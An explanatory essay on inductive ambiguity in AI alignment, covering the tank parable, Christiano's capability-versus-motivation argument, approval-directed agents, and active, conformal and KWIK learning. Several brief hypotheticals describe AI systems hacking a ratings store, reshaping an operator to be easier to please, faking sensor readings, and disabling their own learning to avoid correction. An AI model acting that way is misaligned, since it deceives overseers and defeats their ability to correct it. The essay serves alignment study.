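# Can a capable reasoner infer what a human meant? Ambiguity as a question of capability or of motivation

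## What it means for a learned concept to be ambiguous

In machine learning, an inductive ambiguity arises when two or more plausible concepts fit the examples a system has learned from but classify some new cases differently. Induction is the step from particular examples to a general rule. Suppose a teacher points to a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry and says yes to each, then points to a yellow carrot and says no. The rule could be "red fruit" or "red object", since the four examples fit both. The teacher's answer for a red fire engine would show which was meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015), an article on the explanatory site Arbital, opens with this puzzle. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that produced much of the early writing on the problem.

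People clear up ambiguities like this all the time, by guessing what the speaker probably had in mind or by asking. Researchers disagree about what would stop an advanced AI from doing the same. It might be unable to spot the second rule, or to work out which rule the teacher meant, which would be a problem of capability. Or it might have the ability but never use it, because nothing in the way it was built ties its behaviour to what the teacher meant. That would be a problem of motivation, which here means whatever determines which of its inferences a system acts on and doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

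### The tank parable

The standard illustration is a story in which an army wants a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, to spot tanks hidden in a forest. Researchers photograph the forest with and without tanks, label the photographs, and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match every label. The network also correctly sorts photographs they held back from training, but on a new set of pictures it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the original tank photographs on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

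This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had relied on cloud, shadow, time of day or how a lab developed the film. The earliest trace comes from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks. He said he had suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The essay tentatively connects the talk with work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague published in 1964. An earlier report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness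 from the images, so the network may have been unable to make this mistake. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend when they printed it in full in 1992, but Hubert left out that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

The story kept changing in the AI safety literature. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites the Dreyfus article but says the tanks were photographed under cloud, the reverse of what the Dreyfuses wrote. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, cite the same article for a story about a network that distinguished Soviet tanks from American ones. Yudkowsky himself put the tanks under cloud in 2008 and in sunshine in 2015.

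Real cases do exist. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they looked different on different days. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that drive a classifier's output, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that such failures are real but rarer than the parable suggests, and that a modern image network would be unlikely to rely on brightness in particular, since standard training brightens and darkens the pictures at random. The parable therefore clearly illustrates one way learning can go wrong, but it is no evidence of how often that happens.

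### Candidate concepts and new cases

The photographs in the story fit at least three rules, which Yudkowsky lists: camouflaged tanks, sunny days, and pictures with brighter pixels. Each is a candidate concept, which learning theorists call a hypothesis. On the training photographs all three give the same answers. In symbols, if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are two candidate concepts, then *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every training picture *x*, while *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*) for some picture outside the training set. A few such pictures are easy to invent:

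| New photograph | "Tanks" | "Sunny days" | "Bright pictures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank under cloud | yes | no | no |
| Empty forest in sunshine | no | yes | yes |
| Empty forest under cloud, overexposed | no | no | yes |

An out-of-sample input is a case unlike those the system trained on, and candidate concepts may classify it differently. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) gives the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs that is then shown a wild cat. Most people would call it a cat, but they draw on experience that the training pictures do not contain.

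The definition needs the word "plausible" because any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, including absurd ones such as "tanks, except on Tuesdays", and a system that tried to account for all of them would never label anything. The usual way to narrow them down is to prefer simpler rules, but in the parable this favours the wrong rule, because brightness is by far the simplest of the three. Yudkowsky therefore counts a case as ambiguous even when one concept is much simpler than its rivals. The narrowing must keep any concept that a person might have been trying to convey, and which concepts those are depends on facts about people as well as pictures.

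Machine-learning researchers also use "ambiguity" in another sense. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) defines a data point *x* as truly ambiguous if and only if *P*(*c* | *x*) > 0 for more than one class *c*, so the input lies where classes overlap. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous in this sense, and even a perfectly trained expert would hesitate over it. An expert would have no trouble with a clear photograph of a tank under cloud, because the difficulty in that case comes from what the training examples left unsettled.

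### Finding an edge and finding a second concept

One remedy is a query, in which the system asks a human to settle an ambiguity. The system can give the human a new picture to label, or ask a question in words, such as which of several categories the human meant. Computer scientists have long studied how a learner can identify a concept with as few labels as possible. Arbital's article uses the tank classifier to show why this may not be enough.

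Suppose, for illustration, that brightness is measured from 0 to 100, and that every tank photograph scores above 70 and every photograph of empty forest below 40. A learner that has decided to classify by brightness still does not know where the boundary lies between 40 and 70. It can find out efficiently by asking about the middle of the gap, so it shows the user random pixels with a brightness of 55. The user does not know why the learner is asking, sees no tank, and answers "not a tank". The learner tries 62.5, then 66.25, and gets the same answer each time. Each question halves the gap, so after ten questions the learner has placed the boundary just below 70, to within three hundredths of a point.

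The learner now has a precise rule for the wrong concept. The user answered all ten questions truthfully, but the answers fit "tanks" just as well as "very bright pictures", because a field of random pixels contains no tank. One photograph of a tank under cloud would have distinguished the two concepts, while more questions about random pixels would not have helped.

A learner that already has both concepts can easily choose that photograph by looking for a case on which they differ. Finding the second concept is a separate task, which some algorithms attempt. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), for instance, describes training several classifiers that fit the same pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand in different ways. A single labelled picture of a cow in a desert can then settle whether the intended concept is the animal or the background. The Arbital learner never finds a second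 concept, because it treats its first as correct and asks only about the details.

### Four tasks that the dispute keeps apart

A system needs four things to get from ambiguous examples to the behaviour the human wanted, and it might manage only some of them.

1. Notice the ambiguity. The system has to register that "tanks" and "bright pictures" both fit its photographs.
2. Infer how the human would resolve it. The photographs are no help with this, but other knowledge might be, since armies have reasons to look for tanks and little reason to pay for a sunshine detector. The system's forecast of what the human would say is the predicted answer.
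3. Judge whether asking is worth the cost. Questions take up people's time, and some answers would change nothing.
4. Act on the result. The system has to sort new pictures by the concept the human meant, even though the brightness rule scored perfectly in training.

In this dispute, noticing an ambiguity and inferring what the user meant count as capability, while acting on that inference counts as motivation. Deciding whether to ask the user involves both. Estimating the chance of a wrong guess is a matter of capability, but how much a wrong guess matters compared with a minute of the user's time depends on what the system is pursuing, which is a matter of motivation.

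Taylor and colleagues want a system that queries the user "only when necessary", and Soares gives an example of one that asks too much. A system learning which outcomes people prefer spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy people need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. The system misjudges how much of the programmers' time to use, but it also can't predict their answers. If it could, it would have known that people care little about wind patterns.

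Arbital's article proposes that the system refer an ambiguity to the user, because the data needed to resolve it automatically is missing. The photographs do lack that data, but it is much less clear whether it is also missing from everything else a capable system might know about the person who took them. A good part of the disagreement depends on the answer.

### When the concept is what people value

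Ambiguity matters more when the concept is "what people value" and the system acts on what it has learned. In value learning, a system learns what humans want from data instead of having designers specify it by hand. Soares imagines a training set in which happy people get high ratings and pointless suffering gets low ones. One simple rule that fits these ratings is that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value, and a system that follows it may build animatronic figures that imitate happiness. He draws the same result from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to seek out the recognisable signs of positive emotion and later acknowledged the flaw. A tank classifier only labels the pictures people give it, many of which will resemble its training pictures, but a system that searches for the highest-rated outcome is likely to reach cases unlike its training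 examples, such as an easily made figure that smiles but isn't a happy person. Adding examples helps only with the gaps that somebody has thought of, and it would be easy to forget to include smiling machines with a low rating. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes a system that both settles on the crude rule and pursues it without restraint. The worry is an old one, though. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* recounts that Yudkowsky used the tank parable to warn against teaching an advanced AI its goals by example.

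### Four positions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the Arbital article that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about a new case, so the open question is its motivation. A reply beneath the same article objects that a system still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot take that knowledge for granted whenever it meets a basic ambiguity. Others reject the separation of capability from motivation and hold that a machine that really understood what people meant would act on it. Another view is that inference alone cannot settle what a person meant because, as *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues, crediting someone with preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world.

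## The view that ambiguity is a question of motivation

Christiano introduces his short comment on Arbital's article as a knee-jerk response. He would try to build systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems compute, particularly about when to ask for clarification. His reason is that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on. For example, it could predict what a human would say if shown an out-of-sample image and two proposed ways to classify it. So the question seems to him to be about "motivation rather than inductive capability".

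Christiano probably wrote the comment on ambiguity in 2015, though copies of the page don't date it. Arbital's data file says the article was created on 17 April 2015 and gives the comments later identifiers than the article. Another comment, in which Christiano (2015) was surprised at how confidently readers had voted on a claim about AI, is dated 28 December and has a later identifier than the comment on ambiguity. If Arbital assigned identifiers in order, he wrote the comment on ambiguity between those two dates.

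### The argument in steps

The comment leaves much of its reasoning unstated. Filled in, it might run like this:

1. A reasoner with a fair model of people can predict what a human would say about an out-of-sample image, given two proposed classifications of it.
2. The prediction exposes the ambiguity. If the reasoner's own rule gives a different label from the one it predicts, the rule is probably not what the human meant. If the prediction is close to even, the reasoner's knowledge of the human doesn't settle the case.
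3. Such a reasoner can therefore notice the ambiguity and infer how the human would resolve it, about as well as anyone could without asking.
4. Having a prediction doesn't make a system act on it.
5. What remains open is whether the system uses the prediction, and that is a matter of motivation.

Christiano states steps 1 and 5, and the rest is what he needs to get from one to the other.

His example assumes that somebody has already proposed two classifications, but the learner in Arbital's story never finds a second concept. Step 2 suggests a way to fill this apparent gap. A reasoner can predict what the photographer would call any picture and compare that with the output of the brightness rule. A mismatch counts against the brightness rule even if the reasoner never wrote down "tanks" as a rival hypothesis, because its model of the person serves as the second concept. Arbital's article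 lists methods that instead look for rivals in the photographs alone. One draws a narrower boundary around the examples, and another blocks the concept already learned and trains again to see whether a different one turns up.

In a later comment, Christiano (2016) discussed a case that shows how much a model of people could add. An AI has to make a safe burrito, and its training examples may not include a burrito with botulinum toxin labelled as bad. The hope on Arbital was that the AI would still avoid the toxin if it stayed close to its good examples, none of which contain it. An AI that could predict people's answers would hardly need the label, since it could easily guess that people would call a poisoned burrito bad.

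The argument applies only to systems that model people. The network in the tank parable has no information about photographers or armies. A commenter on Arbital's article also doubts that a learner can rely on a model of people while it is still learning one.

### A tank under cloud and a wooden decoy

Suppose a system has learned the brightness rule from the army's photographs and also knows a good deal about armies from other sources. It receives a photograph of a tank under cloud. The candidate concepts give different labels for the photograph, but the system can predict what the army's analyst would say. It assigns a 97% probability to "tank", because armies need to find tanks in any weather.

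The next photograph shows a wooden decoy at the edge of the trees. The training photographs contained no decoys, so they fit "working tanks" and "things that look like tanks" equally well. An analyst picking targets for air strikes wouldn't want the decoy labelled as a tank, but one who wants a first pass over thousands of photographs, with people checking every hit, might well want that. This time the forecast is 55% "tank" and 45% "not a tank".

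If the system always picks the more likely answer, it will misjudge about 3 in 100 pictures like the tank under cloud and 45 in 100 like the decoy. So it doesn't need to ask about the tank, but it should ask about the decoy unless a mistake would hardly matter. A system that asked the user about every disagreement between candidate concepts would ask about both.

Several systems could make exactly these forecasts and still behave differently:

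| What the system does | Tank under cloud (97% "tank") | Wooden decoy (55% "tank") |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the brightness rule | labels it "not a tank" | labels it by the light |
| Asks whenever candidate concepts disagree | asks | asks |
| Acts on the likelier answer and never asks | labels it "tank" | labels it "tank", with a 45% chance of error |
| Acts on the predicted answer and asks when it is uncertain | labels it "tank" | asks |

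Since the forecasts are the same in every row, the differences in behaviour come from what each system does with them. The table also shows that "motivated to ask" is too loose a description of what Christiano needs, because a system could ask about every picture, receive truthful answers, and still label by brightness. The system must be motivated to act on the answer it predicts, and to ask where that prediction is uncertain.

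Even a well-motivated system still needs some capability, because its forecasts have to be well calibrated. Of all the answers to which it gives a 97% chance of being right, about 97% should be right. If only 60% are, the system will skip questions that it should have asked.

### Where the predictions would come from

The 97% forecast has to come from what the system knows about people, and Soares made a similar point in 2015. The learner in his example, which asks about the wind long before it asks about brains, has only labelled outcomes to learn from. But he writes that a system with a sufficiently refined model of humans may already have the data to deduce whether people care more about the wind or about brains, "given that the right question is asked". He expected the difficulty to be getting the system to use that knowledge properly. Soares was writing for MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute,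 so the two sides were closer on this point than the exchange on Arbital might suggest.

Soares also sketches such a design, which he calls a "do what I mean" architecture. Designers would mark off part of the system's model of the world as the model of its operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it, and let those preferences adjust the system's ratings of possible outcomes. He sees hazards in this. The marked-off part has to keep referring to the operator even as the system's picture of a person changes from a simple chooser to a shifting mass of cells and atoms. The system may also find that it can score well by turning the operator into someone easier to please, and designers can't just forbid it to influence the operator, because every query does that. Soares therefore leaves open more than a problem of motivation, since designers must identify the operator's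 preferences within a complicated model as well as get the system to act on them.

Developers might be able to train a system directly to predict which distinctions matter to people. Often the hard part of asking a question is realising that there is a distinction to ask about. In a 2022 online discussion of a general-purpose chatbot told to buy furniture its user will like, one participant thought the chatbot would need to ask something like twenty questions about sofa styles, and that developers could train it to find the right ones. People can cleanly label which new distinctions matter to them, so a system can learn to predict this much as it learns to predict other things. For example, developers might show people pairs of sofas that differ in one respect and record who minds the difference.

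Another participant doubted that developers would need to, since the makers of a weak furniture chatbot could list the relevant questions themselves. He added that a highly capable chatbot could get good ratings from customers in other ways, such as by hacking into the system that stores them. This second worry is about what a system does with its knowledge of which distinctions matter, not whether it can learn them, so it fits Christiano's division between capability and motivation rather well.

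Christiano returned to the ease of prediction in *Corrigibility*, a June 2017 post. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for AI systems that help people correct the systems' mistakes, stay in control and clarify their own preferences, among other things. He argues that a system doesn't need a particularly accurate model of a person to predict that she wants her robot to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. He disagrees with Yudkowsky's suggestion that this only seems easy from a human point of view. He thinks it is easier to predict whether a plan misleads somebody, given a description of it, than to devise a deceptive plan. He adds that as a system gets smarter, it becomes less likely to mispredict the person who supervises it.

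Predicting that people object to lies is much easier, though, than predicting what an analyst would call a wooden decoy. Christiano also says that his discussion mostly applies on the training distribution, that is, to cases like those the system trained on. He sets aside how reliable the predictor is elsewhere, and thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. But the ambiguities in this dispute arise on inputs unlike those the system trained on.

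He could answer that a picture that is out-of-sample for the tank classifier may be ordinary for a model of people, which has learned from much more than one army's photographs. This seems right for the tank under cloud. It is less convincing for the strange outcomes a powerful system might reach by searching for a high rating, because there may be no record of people reacting to anything like them.

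### Preferences about how a system computes

Christiano's remedy is for a system to respect people's preferences about how it reaches a result, as well as their preferences about the result itself, such as wanting the tanks found. An analyst may want the system to ask about a borderline picture before labelling it, even when its guess would have been right. A system that respects such preferences needs no special rule for ambiguity, because asking is one of the things people sometimes want it to do. Christiano suggests the same approach to corrigibility and to mind crime, the worry that a system might simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

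*Approval directed agents*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, describes a design that could work this way. A human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most actions, so he can oversee many such agents and still have free time.

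Suppose Hugh would rate a correct label 1, a wrong label 0 and a question 0.8. For the photograph of the tank under cloud, the label "tank" has an expected rating of 0.97, so Arthur applies it. For the decoy, that label has an expected rating of only 0.55, so the same rule leads Arthur to ask a question.

Arthur's behaviour depends heavily on how Hugh rates its actions. In the essay, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because that action is most likely to be best. Christiano advises Hugh to reward whatever was best given what Arthur could know beforehand, to penalise a collapse much more heavily than needless caution, or to do both. The first, careless way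 of rating would also stop Arthur from asking about the decoy. Hugh knows whether decoys count, so he would always rate a correct label above a question. Asking would get 0, so Arthur would guess "tank" for an expected 0.55.

The essay gives an example from Christiano's own programming. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict what he would say. The model could then decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more training data. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* extends this idea by defining an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him about the action instead of taking it. Arthur then judges everything it does by the answer it predicts Hugh would give, even when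 it doesn't ask.

However, Christiano doesn't want Arthur to rely on predictions alone. When the stakes are high, he writes, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur knows what he wants, so that Arthur also asks when it only believes it knows. The tank example needs the same change, because a system that never asks when it is 97% confident may never get evidence that it should be less confident.

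Christiano also acknowledges that the approach is weaker when a system can learn only from examples. Arthur's designers can describe Hugh's rating in a sentence if Arthur can answer questions in ordinary language. But if Arthur can only generalise from labelled cases, they have to teach "what Hugh would approve of" by example too, and Arthur could misread that concept just as the network misread "tanks". Christiano says he feels less comfortable with this version and wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

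### Trying to do what someone wants

By 2018 Christiano had built the distinction into his definition of alignment. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He calls this "intent alignment" in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). Suppose the operator prefers oranges, but her system buys apples because it believes she likes them. Christiano counts the system as aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted and was mistaken about what that was. An aligned system would also try to do what she wants when deciding whether to ask about the fruit, so it would consider how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is, and how annoying she would find the question.

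In the case of the photographs, the definition separates capability from motivation fairly clearly. A system that forecasts "tank" at 97% and still labels by brightness is not trying to do what the analyst wants. A system that considers asking about the decoy, decides against it and guesses wrong has made an honest mistake. A system that does not notice that decoys raise a question has also made an honest mistake, provided it is otherwise trying to do what the analyst wants.

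Christiano accepts that an aligned system can therefore miss an ambiguity altogether, and that the damage may be great. He has said that a system that doesn't recognise a decision as morally important might destroy value because it doesn't realise what it would gain by asking, but that it is not resisting correction. Some readers objected that his definition makes such failures sound less urgent than failures of motivation, when helping people to understand their own values, for instance, may be just as pressing. He conceded that a definition is a bad way to decide which research deserves priority, and said that he mostly wanted to discuss the problems separately.

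He also calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it's unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Christiano thinks it's a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that they are motivated to maximise it. A tank classifier was trained to match the labels on the photographs, and both "tanks" and "bright pictures" matched them perfectly. To learn which inference the classifier acts on, researchers would have to find pictures for which the brightness rule and the predicted answer differ, and see which one its labels match.

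## The view that a learner must detect ambiguity before it can model people

Christiano's argument begins with a reasoner that already has a fair model of people. A reader commenting on Arbital's article replied that a learning system first has to acquire that model. If its designers are using induction to teach it what a "user" is or what a user "wants", they can't assume it already knows this every time it makes a basic induction. The system would need a model of the user to resolve ambiguities, but it couldn't build that model without resolving them.

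Suppose the labels for the army's photographs reach the system as keystrokes from an analyst's computer. "The user" might mean the analyst, whoever is sitting at her desk, or just the keystrokes. She types every label herself during training, so all three meanings fit the training data. They stop matching when a colleague borrows her desk, or if the system finds a way to enter labels itself. A system that tries to resolve this ambiguity by predicting what the user would say must first decide which of the three to predict.

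Taylor and colleagues give a similar example in which developers want a system to put food in a room. They might train it on readings from a camera and a scale, with labels from people, or have someone in the room press a button whenever there is food. Suppose the system can make an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person. The object would produce the same readings and the same button press as a real sandwich, so the system couldn't tell from the training data which of the two to make. If it learned "what the user wants" from those button presses, its model of the user would have the same ambiguity.

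### Building on easier inferences

In the next comment, the writer agrees with this reply and adds that a system can use the results of easier or earlier inferences to guide harder or later ones. (Surviving copies of the page don't show who wrote either comment.) The writer calls this bootstrapping, and warns that designers must think hard about how it works and how confident they are in its lowest levels.

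A system might first learn to pick out objects, then to recognise which of them are people, then to predict what those people do and say, and only then to forecast what a particular analyst would call a wooden decoy. It can check much of what it learns without asking anyone. For example, it can predict the next word in a conversation and then see whether it was right, far more often than people could label photographs for it. This helps Christiano's case, since plentiful evidence could settle many of the early ambiguities. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may even have learned most of these skills before anyone gives it a task.

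Errors at lower levels can still cause errors at higher ones. If there are five steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%. The 97% forecast for the tank under cloud likewise assumes that the system has identified the right person. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it hasn't, and that its forecast is then right only half the time. The chance that "tank" is the right answer falls to about 92%, but a system that never considers that it may have the wrong person will still act as if the chance were 97%.

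A system might also learn to model people well only after it has become capable at other tasks. Taylor and colleagues think that a system may need a detailed psychological model of a human to imitate that human at a complex task, such as designing a new type of jet engine. Learning such a model might be much harder than learning to do the engineering directly. If so, a system could be a very capable engineer before it could predict what its users would say about an unusual design. Christiano needs only a moderately good predictor, though, which a system might learn much sooner.

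Later learning can also disrupt a system's earlier concepts. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to make diamond. They label outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then adopts a nuclear model of physics, whose basic parts are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. The tool may now fail to find any carbon, which would leave the system indifferent between nearly all outcomes. Something similar could happen to its concept of a user. One possible remedy is for the system to reinterpret its old training data whenever its model of the world improves, so that the labels refer to the right things again. Soares finds this promising but thinks formalising it would require new ideas.

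He also describes how an early mistake could become hard to correct. In his example, a system gives high ratings to outcomes full of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to make fewer figures. If it can remove the part of itself that learns from new data, doing so may score well by its current ratings. Designers therefore can't assume that a better model of people, learned later, will correct earlier errors.

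### Why a learner might ask about the wind first

The learner is stuck at an early stage of this process if it spends a week on wind patterns and another on elevation before it asks about brains. Soares wants a safe learner to identify new dimensions that might matter and that its training data doesn't cover, and to ask its operators about them. But data that covers neither wind nor brains gives the learner no reason to ask about one before the other.

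The delay could be long. Suppose the outcomes vary in 10,000 ways that the training data doesn't cover, and the learner asks about 100 of them a day in random order. On average, it will take about 50 days to ask about brains, and it may act on its ratings in the meantime. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. By that argument the questions about wind have some value, since people would object to constant hurricane-force winds. But an ordinary programmer would still want the learner to ask about brains first.

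Soares suggests studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples, or finding some other compact criterion for deciding which ambiguities matter. The first suggestion may offer a way out of the circle. People generalise from a handful of cases partly because they start with expectations about which concepts are likely. Designers could perhaps build similar expectations into a learner without giving it any representation of a person, so that it could ask sensible questions before it could predict anybody's answers. They would still have to discover those expectations, probably by studying people.

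### Spreading belief over several rules

Taylor and colleagues put detecting inductive ambiguity first among the eight topics in their research agenda. They want a system to recognise when it has too little experience to make a critical decision safely, and they want unusually strong guarantees, such as a guarantee that it will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. The methods they survey use the human only as a source of labels, so none needs a model of people.

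A Bayesian classifier assigns probabilities to several possibilities and updates them as labels come in. Taylor and colleagues imagine one with a variable *L* that represents how much light levels matter to the label. If the photographs leave *L* unsettled, the classifier automatically becomes uncertain about a tank under cloud, because that label depends on *L*, but remains confident about a tank in sunshine.

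Bayes' rule makes clear how much this depends on the classifier's starting point. For two candidate concepts,

P(tanks | data) / P(bright | data) = [P(data | tanks) / P(data | bright)] × [P(tanks) / P(bright)].

Both concepts fit every training photograph perfectly, so the first ratio on the right is 1. A million more photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud would not change the odds. If the odds started even, the classifier gives a tank under cloud a 50% chance of counting as a "tank", which is a good reason for it to query a human.

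Suppose the designers favour simple rules in a standard way, by halving a rule's starting probability for each extra binary digit needed to write it down. If "tanks" takes 20 more digits than "bright pictures", the starting odds against it are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. With a preference this strong, the classifier would give the tank under cloud roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being a "tank", so it would not raise the kind of ambiguity that Yudkowsky wants it to raise.

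Taylor and colleagues say that it is quite difficult in practice to have the right variables in the first place and to keep track of all the probabilities efficiently. They also note that ordinary neural networks are notoriously overconfident. One partial remedy uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that dropout approximates a type of statistical model that tracks its own uncertainty. A network can process the same picture several times with different parts switched off, and disagreement among the results is a sign of uncertainty. But if the network relies on brightness whichever parts are off, the results for the tank under cloud will agree, and the network will look certain.

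### Choosing which examples to ask about

An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for labels that will eliminate some of them. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank parable, a network is meant to distinguish Soviet tanks, all photographed in sunshine, from American ones, all photographed under cloud. An active learner could generate a picture of an American tank in sunshine or, more realistically, find one in a large collection of unlabelled photographs. Once the user labels it "American", the learner can eliminate the hypothesis that brightness separates the two classes.

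Guarantees for active learners usually require either a very simple set of hypotheses or test cases drawn independently from a distribution available to the learner during training. Taylor and colleagues consider both requirements far too strong for general use. For example, the Soviets might hear about the tank classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. The pictures the classifier receives would then depend on its behavior, so the guarantees would no longer hold.

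Some of the theory also measures ambiguity in a way that could miss the problem. Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, which helps bound the number of labels an active learner needs, defines the distance between two concepts as the probability that they classify a randomly drawn case differently. If every case comes from the army's original collection, "tanks" and "bright pictures" classify every picture the same way, so the distance between them is zero. The distance is above zero only if the distribution includes pictures such as tanks under cloud.

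In another variant, published by Beygelzimer and colleagues in 2016, the learner can ask for a counterexample to a hypothesis. In some cases this speeds up learning exponentially. It would also help the Arbital learner that wastes its questions on random pixels. If the user could see that the learner's rule was "call bright pictures tanks", she would probably think straight away of a tank under cloud, a picture the learner would never have thought of. But she has to understand the rule to refute it, which is hard when the rule exists only as millions of numerical weights. Taylor and colleagues think that more complex systems may need more transparent hypotheses for this to work.

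### Sets of labels that are usually right

Conformal prediction, a method associated with Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, gives each case a set of plausible labels rather than a single label. Designers can choose how often the set should contain the correct label, say 95% of the time. A set containing both "tank" and "not a tank" marks a picture as ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues point out that the predictor must usually give such sets for ambiguous cases, since otherwise it would miss its 95% target.

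However, the target is an average. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 photographs show tanks under cloud. A predictor could give the set "not a tank" for all 40, get the other 960 right, and still reach 96%. It would meet its target but fail on the pictures that reveal what the user meant. Ignoring ambiguous cases pulls the average below the target only if those cases are common enough.

The method also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the cases would have been just as probable in any other order. This is only slightly weaker than assuming independent cases from one fixed distribution. If the army photographs tanks only in sunshine in June and only under cloud in July, the assumption fails and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Taylor and colleagues also object that even a true 95% is too low for systems where a single error could do great harm.

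### Learners that know what they know

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, comes closer to what Taylor and colleagues want. The learner labels a case only when all its remaining candidate concepts agree. If they disagree significantly, it abstains by outputting ⊥, and a human can then provide the label. The cases don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so an opponent could choose them.

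Take three candidate concepts that fit the army's photographs equally well: "tank", "bright", and "tank and bright".

| Photograph | "Tank" | "Bright" | "Tank and bright" | The learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in sunshine | yes | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Empty forest under cloud | no | no | no | "no" |
| Tank under cloud | yes | no | no | abstains |
| Empty forest in sunshine | no | yes | no | abstains |

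Suppose the tank under cloud arrives first. The learner abstains and the analyst answers "yes", which eliminates both "bright" and "tank and bright". Only "tank" is left, so the learner can label the empty forest in sunshine without asking. If the sunny forest had arrived first, the analyst's "no" would have eliminated only "bright". The learner would then have needed a second label, for the tank under cloud.

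The learner asks for at most two labels here. In general, if a finite set *H* contains the correct concept and the labels contain no errors, the learner abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of candidates. Each time it abstains, at least two candidates disagree, so the correct label eliminates at least one. The correct concept is never eliminated, so after |*H*| − 1 eliminations it is the only one left and the learner has nothing more to ask. The learner also never gives a wrong label, because it answers only when all remaining candidates agree, and the correct concept is among them.

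This safety requires extra questions. Suppose a learner knows that the rule is "brightness of at least *t*", where *t* is a whole number from 41 to 70, but not that *t* is 70. If it could choose its own pictures, it could halve the range each time and find *t* in at most five questions. But a KWIK learner must take pictures in the order they arrive. If their brightness rises from 41 to 69 in steps of one, each label eliminates only one candidate, and the learner abstains 29 times, which is the limit for 30 candidates.

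Errors in the labels are more serious. If the analyst carelessly types "no" for the tank under cloud, the learner eliminates "tank" and, in this simple version, can't bring it back. In versions that allow for noise, each candidate concept assigns probabilities to the labels, so eliminating a candidate takes repeated evidence, and the learner generally needs more labels.

### When the right concept is missing

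The bound depends on realizability, the assumption that the correct concept is among those the learner considers. If "tank" is removed from the table above, only "bright" and "tank and bright" remain. Both label a tank under cloud "no", so the learner labels it "no" without abstaining. The limit on abstentions falls from two to one, even though the learner is now wrong. It may abstain once, for an empty forest in sunshine, and the analyst's answer will leave it with "tank and bright". It will then never abstain again, and it will miss every tank under cloud.

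A single correct label for such a tank would eliminate the last candidate, and the empty set would clearly show that something is missing. But the learner doesn't ask for labels when its candidates agree. Designers could have the analyst check 1 in every 100 confident labels at random. She would then find the mistake after about 100 misclassified tanks on average, which is useful but far from a guarantee against significant errors.

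Another answer is to include many more concepts. Suppose the correct label depends on ten yes-or-no features of a picture, such as whether it shows a tank, whether it is bright and whether there is snow on the ground. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of picture and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for labelling them. If the learner admits every rule, the correct one is among them. But for any kind of picture that nobody has labelled, exactly half of the remaining rules give "yes" and half give "no". The learner therefore abstains on each kind until a human has labelled it, and never generalises. To be useful, it has to leave out some rules, which is safe only if nobody could have meant them.

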